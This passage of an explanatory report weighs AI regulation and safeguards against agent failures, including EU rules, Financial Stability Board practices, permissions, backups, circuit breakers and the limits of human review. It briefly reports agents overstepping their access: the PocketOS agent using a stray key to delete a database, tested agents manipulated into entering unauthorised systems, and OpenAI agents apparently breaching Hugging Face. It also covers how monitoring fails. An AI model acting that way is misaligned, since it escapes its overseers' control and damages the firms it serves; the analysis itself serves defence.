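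Companies also neglect some present harms for reasons that would remain even if people talked less about extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that they concentrate on risks that the law covers, that affect their profits, or that are easy to identify. By that account, companies do more about hate speech than about lost skills because regulators can penalise them for hate speech and because lost skills are harder to detect.

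The idea that attention to one danger takes attention from the other is most plausible for specialists, who are scarce. Someone who can find dangerous behaviour in an AI model could often study either kind, so a laboratory that hires that person to study one leaves fewer people to study the other.

### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a product powerful enough to end humanity also sounds worth enormous investment. Companies may well benefit from that impression, but their warnings can still be true. Some warnings also cost companies money, as when OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its safety tests.

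Companies' requests to lawmakers are a better test of Gebru's charge. Several AI executives signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump in September 2026, which fits her claim that they want to regulate themselves. But in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory rules, including a government power to block risky training.

Compulsory rules could still favour large companies. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, a firm with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A law on extreme risks would be much stronger evidence for the distraction argument if it also limited companies' liability for ordinary harms, or overrode state laws on discrimination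 and deepfakes.

### How the rules divide attention

The European Union's AI Act covers both present and extreme dangers. One part deals with sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and another with general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The EU's definition covers much more than the failure of a shared service, including serious, large-scale harm to health, safety or rights.

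Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations and kept those on sensitive uses, so attention to one did not displace the other. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on sensitive uses, but mainly because technical standards were late.

| | EU rules for the largest models | Amodei's proposed US law | Financial supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
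| Status | In force since August 2025 | A proposal | Existing powers, with new work on AI |
| Who has duties | Developers of the models | The leading AI laboratories | Financial firms and some suppliers |
| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation | Risky training and AI that quickly builds stronger AI | Cyberattacks, shared suppliers and traders reacting alike |
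| Main tools | Model tests, security and incident reports | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Inspections, simulations and tests of resilience |

None of these measures would clearly have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The EU's list of sensitive uses does not include ordinary coding, and its rules for large models govern the model rather than the access a customer gives it. Amodei's proposal would apply to laboratories, not to the businesses that use their models.

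Thresholds can also exclude everyday harms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A thousand unrelated accidents costing $2 million each would not qualify, although they would total $2 billion.

Financial supervisors come closest to watching the links between firms. In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, which puts them under direct oversight. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The Bank of England and its partners are also simulating how AI fund managers might react to each other.

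### What falls between the rules

Suppose a retailer's agent misreads an order for 100 heaters as 10,000 and sends it to a manufacturer's agent. The manufacturer's agent buys parts, and a haulage company's agent cancels other deliveries to make room. The developers may have tested their models, and each firm its own agent, but none of the rules above clearly requires anyone to test all three agents together. Each firm would also have only part of the record of what happened.

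The EU's voluntary code for developers mentions conflict and collusion between AI systems. But a developer can't easily test for these in a supply chain it can't see, with agents it doesn't control. Financial supervisors might notice if a bank's agent were involved, but they have little authority over the retailer or the haulage company.

Another gap is the oversight of shared models outside finance. EU cybersecurity law requires many hospitals, airlines and power companies to manage risks from their own suppliers. Each organisation could manage those risks well without knowing that the others depend on the same model. The slow loss of skills and alternatives is even harder to assign to a regulator, because it involves no incident to report.

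Loi and colleagues suspect that people who rank dangers by calculation favour those with short, easily modelled causes, which could explain such gaps. Their example of a danger that could be overlooked is rights violations that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a larger threat. A failure that passes through several firms also has a long cause that is hard to model. It can look too minor to people worried about extinction and too hypothetical to people who work with today's victims.

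### Could small incidents hide a large danger?

Frequent minor accidents might also make people take large dangers less seriously. If every story about a deleted database ends with a restored backup, readers may conclude that AI failures always turn out fine.

Research on natural disasters suggests that the answer depends on how people see a near miss. In a 2012 study, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but more if they saw it as one that almost did. The PocketOS incident fits either description, since the company got its data back, but only because Railway had off-site copies.

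False alarms can do similar damage. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher rates of false warnings. Wrongly blaming an AI agent for an accident, as news outlets around the world apparently did in headlines about the lost Swedish television series, could make people doubt the next report. Predictions of doom could have the same effect if the predicted dates pass without disaster. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses real risks but thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse.

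Small accidents can draw attention to larger dangers. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little radiation and caused no known deaths, but US regulators tightened safety rules and public opposition to nuclear power grew.

It is unclear which effect is stronger for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could provide a first test, because one group read only about immediate harms. If that group rated existential risks lower than the control group did, this would support the worry.

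## Which safeguards work against both everyday harm and systemic failure?

Narrow permissions, separate backups, staged releases and automatic limits protect both the firm that uses an agent and the organisations that depend on that firm. Varied models and separated networks mostly protect other organisations, so a firm has less reason to pay for them. Human approval works when people review only a few important decisions, but fails when they have to approve thousands a day. Most of the evidence comes from older technology, because researchers have rarely tested these safeguards on agents in real businesses.

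| Safeguard | What it limits | Who benefits most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Blast radius | The firm and its customers | Setup work, and tasks the agent can't do |
| Separate backups | Permanent damage | The firm and its customers | Storage, and practice at restoring data |
| Testing and staged release | Common-cause failure | Everyone who uses the same product | Slower updates |
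| Varied models | Common-cause failure and cascades | Other firms | More testing, and sometimes a weaker model |
| Separated networks | Cascades | Other firms | Less automation between firms |
| Spending limits and circuit breakers | Speed | The firm and others | Interruptions to legitimate work |

### Narrow permissions

A firm can give each agent its own access key that limits what the agent can read, change or delete and expires after a set time. The system that holds the data enforces those limits, so they still work if the agent misunderstands its task or follows an attacker's instructions. PocketOS would not have lost its database if the key its agent used could only manage web domains.

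Someone has to work out what access each task requires. An agent with too little will keep stopping, and staff may then give it broad access to save time.

There is good evidence that safeguards work in ordinary computer security. Australia's cyber agency estimated that four measures together would have stopped at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it dealt with: limiting administrators' privileges, controlling which programs can run, promptly patching applications, and promptly patching operating systems. The estimate does not show how much limiting privileges would have achieved alone.

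Tests can reveal where an agent's permissions matter. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer whose testers found they could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Such an attempt does no harm if the agent's access key doesn't permit the action.

The OCC (2026), the main US regulator of national banks, tells its examiners that a bank can classify risk by the consequences of a failure rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. By its reasoning, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

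### Backups and emergency services

A backup is separate only if whatever destroys the original can't reach the copy. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the shipping company Maersk. The servers that controlled access to Maersk's network kept copies of each other's data, but the malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Maersk used the surviving copy to rebuild about 4,000 servers in ten days.

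Firms also need to practise restoring their data. When an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its live database by mistake in 2017, staff found that none of the five backup methods was working reliably. They recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

Ten days of rebuilding could be enough to frighten a bank's depositors. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have to keep a completely separate standby system, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly on empty machines. Her idea of one bank taking over another's basic functions draws on "Power Banking", a Ukrainian programme that keeps a shared network of bank branches running during blackouts.

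The second bank would need a recent and trustworthy record of the first bank's balances to take over basic services after a cyberattack. In the United States, an industry programme called Sheltered Harbor already has banks store such records every night in a standard format, cut off from their main networks. The second bank could then let customers withdraw, say, $500 a week while engineers repaired the first. This would not help if both banks relied on the same failed supplier, and extra copies of customer data give thieves more places to steal it from.

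### Testing and staged release

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written by the researchers behind the twelve reliability measures, recommends that firms set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves the test environment. It recommends higher minimums for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. It also recommends repeating the tests regularly, because providers often update their models.

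They estimate that unattended agents in critical infrastructure would probably need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and wrote in March 2026 that no agent came close. These are recommendations based on laboratory tests, and nobody has yet shown that firms following them have fewer accidents.

In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group of customers and waits before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have withdrawn the update before it reached the others.

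Rare faults are harder to catch. If a new model makes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks, the error has a 63% chance of occurring during a first stage of 10,000 tasks. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 tasks, and the supplier would still need some way to notice the error. A small first stage can also miss faults that appear only under unusual conditions. The defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had been deployed for more than three months before heavy load exposed it.

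### Varied models and separated networks

Spreading firms across several models can reduce how many a shared fault disables, but some firms may have to use a worse model. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that share a model, an average of ten fail each month, and a shared fault disables all 1,000 about once every 17 years.

Now suppose that 500 of the firms switch to a second model that has the same chance of a shared fault but makes more isolated errors. Each of these firms now has a 1.5% monthly chance of failing instead of 1%, which raises the average number of failures from 10 to 12.5 a month. A shared fault now disables 500 firms about once every eight years, but all 1,000 fail together only about once every 3,300 years. The switch protects the economy better against a total failure, but the firms that switched have more accidents.

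The figure of 3,300 years assumes that the two models' faults are independent, which an earlier experiment gives reason to doubt. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, apparently because people found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI models may have more in common than those programs did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Princeton's researchers found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar reliability scores, though models with similar scores may still fail on different tasks.

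Separating networks limits how far a failure can spread, but it also makes it harder to get help from outside. Québec largely escaped the 2003 blackout because its power grid connects to its neighbours through equipment that blocks such disturbances. Texas also has a mostly separate grid, so it could import little electricity when a freeze shut down many of its power stations in February 2021. More than 200 people died in the storm and the blackouts. Firms that separate their agents would need another way to help each other, such as staff who can take orders by phone.

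### Circuit breakers and stop controls

An automatic limit might stop an agent after five deletions in an hour or $500 of spending in a day. It costs little and would have prevented the $47,000 bills from agents stuck in loops. The limit should cut off the agent's access rather than send it a message to stop, which it may not obey. It will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and an agent stopped halfway through a task may leave inconsistent records.

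Stock exchanges have more experience with automatic stops, and the results are mixed. On four days in March 2020, US share prices fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute pause in all trading. The fall did not reach 13%, which would have triggered a second pause, on any of those days. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before the market shut. Regulators suspended the rules after four days. The pause probably encouraged selling because the two limits were so close together, so a badly chosen limit can cause panic instead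 of preventing it.

Breeden has asked whether markets need similar controls that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. Exchanges can already halt trading for everyone. To halt only AI agents, they would need to know which orders came from agents, and doing so might remove buyers when the market most needed them. In the 2010 flash crash, many trading firms' own systems paused automatically, which left fewer buyers while prices were falling.

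### Why human approval fails at volume

If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking every action would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Many firms use agents to avoid paying for that much labour.

People also become worse at spotting problems when problems are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so doctors learned to ignore them.

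Coding agents present a similar problem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show how many harmful ones users approved, but it does show that approval had become routine. Anthropic had earlier found that, in its own use, restricting the files and websites Claude Code could reach cut permission requests by 84%. Narrow permissions can therefore make human approval more useful by giving people fewer requests to check.

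Officials have reached similar conclusions. Breeden said relying on a person to check every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". The limits of human review at scale also shaped the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 advice, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

A second AI system can check far more actions than a person, but it may miss the same problems as the first, especially if both use the same model. A firm could also ask people to approve only the most dangerous actions. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the Board's June draft suggested this for high-risk actions such as payments above a set amount. If only 1% of the 10,000 actions needed approval, the checks would take 50 minutes a day. An attacker could still split one large payment into many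 small ones, so the firm would also need to limit the daily total.

### When only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring cannot make an agent's risk acceptable if the agent can take irreversible actions that monitoring cannot intercept. In their example, under the worst conditions the firm plans for, an agent causes an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of sessions. These losses alone push the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions above the firm's limit of $2,500.

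The irreversible losses make up 59% of those worst sessions. The average loss is therefore at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500, even if monitoring and recovery eliminate every other kind of loss. More generally, if irreversible losses are at least L and occur with probability p, the average across the worst share q of sessions is at least:

L × p ÷ q

This applies when p is smaller than q. If p is larger, the average is at least L. A firm can make this calculation before it builds the agent. If the result is above its limit, the firm has to make some of the irreversible actions impossible for the agent, either by withholding permission or by assigning them to a separate process the agent does not control. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the cheapest acceptable design prevented about 99% of these actions, even though prevention had the highest unit cost of the three safeguards.

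The dollar amounts are invented, and the proof assumes that neither monitoring nor recovery affects the irreversible actions. Much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The assumption is reasonable if an agent sends an instant payment that cannot be recalled and a reviewer sees it a minute later. It fails if the bank holds the payment until the reviewer approves it, because the review can stop the loss. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works in a similar way.

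In the example, review before the action would meet the firm's limit only if reviewers stopped about 92% of the irreversible losses. If they missed 30%, as people did in the search experiment, the average loss in the worst sessions would still be about $8,900.

Nagaraj and Lee also model attackers who adapt, and find that better monitoring leads an attacker with limited resources to concentrate on the irreversible actions that monitoring can't stop. Monitoring has to keep improving as attackers do, whereas removing a dangerous ability protects against stronger attackers too. That protection depends on the ability actually being gone, which it wasn't at PocketOS.

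### The Financial Stability Board's practices

On June 10, 2026, the Financial Stability Board proposed twelve voluntary practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms in a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It published the final version on October 15.

| Practice | What it asks firms to do |
|---|---|
| Strategic direction | Have the board and senior managers align AI use with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk |
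| Governance | Decide who is responsible for what |
| Risk management | Add AI to existing risk processes and keep records of its uses |
| Adaptability | Update skills and controls as AI changes |
| Risk assessment | Assess each use before it starts and afterwards |
| Selection | Choose a model that suits the task and its risks |
| Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| Explainability | Understand how a system reaches its results, or add other controls |
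| Performance | Test and monitor each use |
| Human oversight | Match supervision to the risk and the system's autonomy |
| Cybersecurity | Include AI in security tests and share information about threats |
| Suppliers | Manage dependence on outside AI companies and plan for disruption |

The Board expects more from large, closely connected firms and from those that use AI in critical functions. After the consultation, it strengthened its advice on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

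That change is sensible because the agent at PocketOS used a key it found in an unrelated file, whereas an employee would usually guess that such a key was not meant for the job. The practices cover most of the safeguards one firm can adopt alone, but they leave the details to the firm, and no regulator has to enforce them.

The draft practices offer less protection against failures that involve many firms, since a bank that follows them may not know how many others use the same model. In its *Response to Consultation*, the campaign group Better Markets called the draft's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the Board did not design the practices to address risks from the most advanced AI models, though some would help firms respond to those risks.

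### Why firms underinvest

Suppose a retailer could separate its agents from its suppliers' agents for $300,000 a year. Doing so would save the retailer $200,000 in expected losses and save other firms $900,000. The retailer will not pay, even though the total savings of $1.1 million exceed the cost. Nagaraj and Lee find that this underinvestment grows with how much harm a firm's failure can spread to others, which supports stricter rules for a payment company than for a small shop.

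One firm's neglect can also make protection less valuable to another, as the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed in 2003. Suppose a break-in would cost a firm $10 million, and each year attackers have a 10% chance of getting in through the firm's own agents and a 20% chance of getting in through a partner's. Securing its own agents reduces the firm's total risk from 28% to 20%, which saves $800,000. If the partner had already secured its agents, the same work would reduce the risk from 10% to zero and save $1 million. If the work costs $900,000, the firm will protect itself only if its partner does too, so both may end up unprotected.

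Legally requiring a minimum level of protection can break this deadlock, and so can making careless firms pay for losses. In October 2015, US card networks made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit-card losses, which banks had usually covered. Visa reported that by December 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen 76% at shops that had installed the readers. Some criminals moved to online fraud, so total fraud fell by less. Liability may work less well when a failure cascades across agents, because investigators would first have to identify whose agent caused the loss.

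A firm can't provide some safeguards alone, even if it is willing to pay for them. Reid and colleagues conclude that as agents deal with more outsiders, protection depends increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single AI model before a failure occurs. A regulator would have to organise this, because if only one firm gave up the best model, it would lose business to competitors.

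### Where the overlap ends

Safeguards for office agents do little to prevent harm from weapons. Backups, for example, can't undo a death from a drone strike. A treaty on autonomous weapons also would not have protected PocketOS's database. The most similar safeguards are narrow permissions for office agents and limits on where and when a weapon may operate.

Safeguards against everyday harm also give only partial protection against financial crises, because narrow permissions won't prevent a crash in which every agent is allowed to sell. Automatic stops can also be dangerous outside markets. A shop can safely freeze an agent that behaves strangely, but a power company might cut off electricity to a hospital by doing so.

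Restricting access also gives some protection against loss of control over advanced AI. Stronger barriers would have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But software enforces these restrictions, and AI systems are getting better at finding flaws in it. A barrier that stops a confused coding agent may not stop a much more capable system that is trying to get past it.
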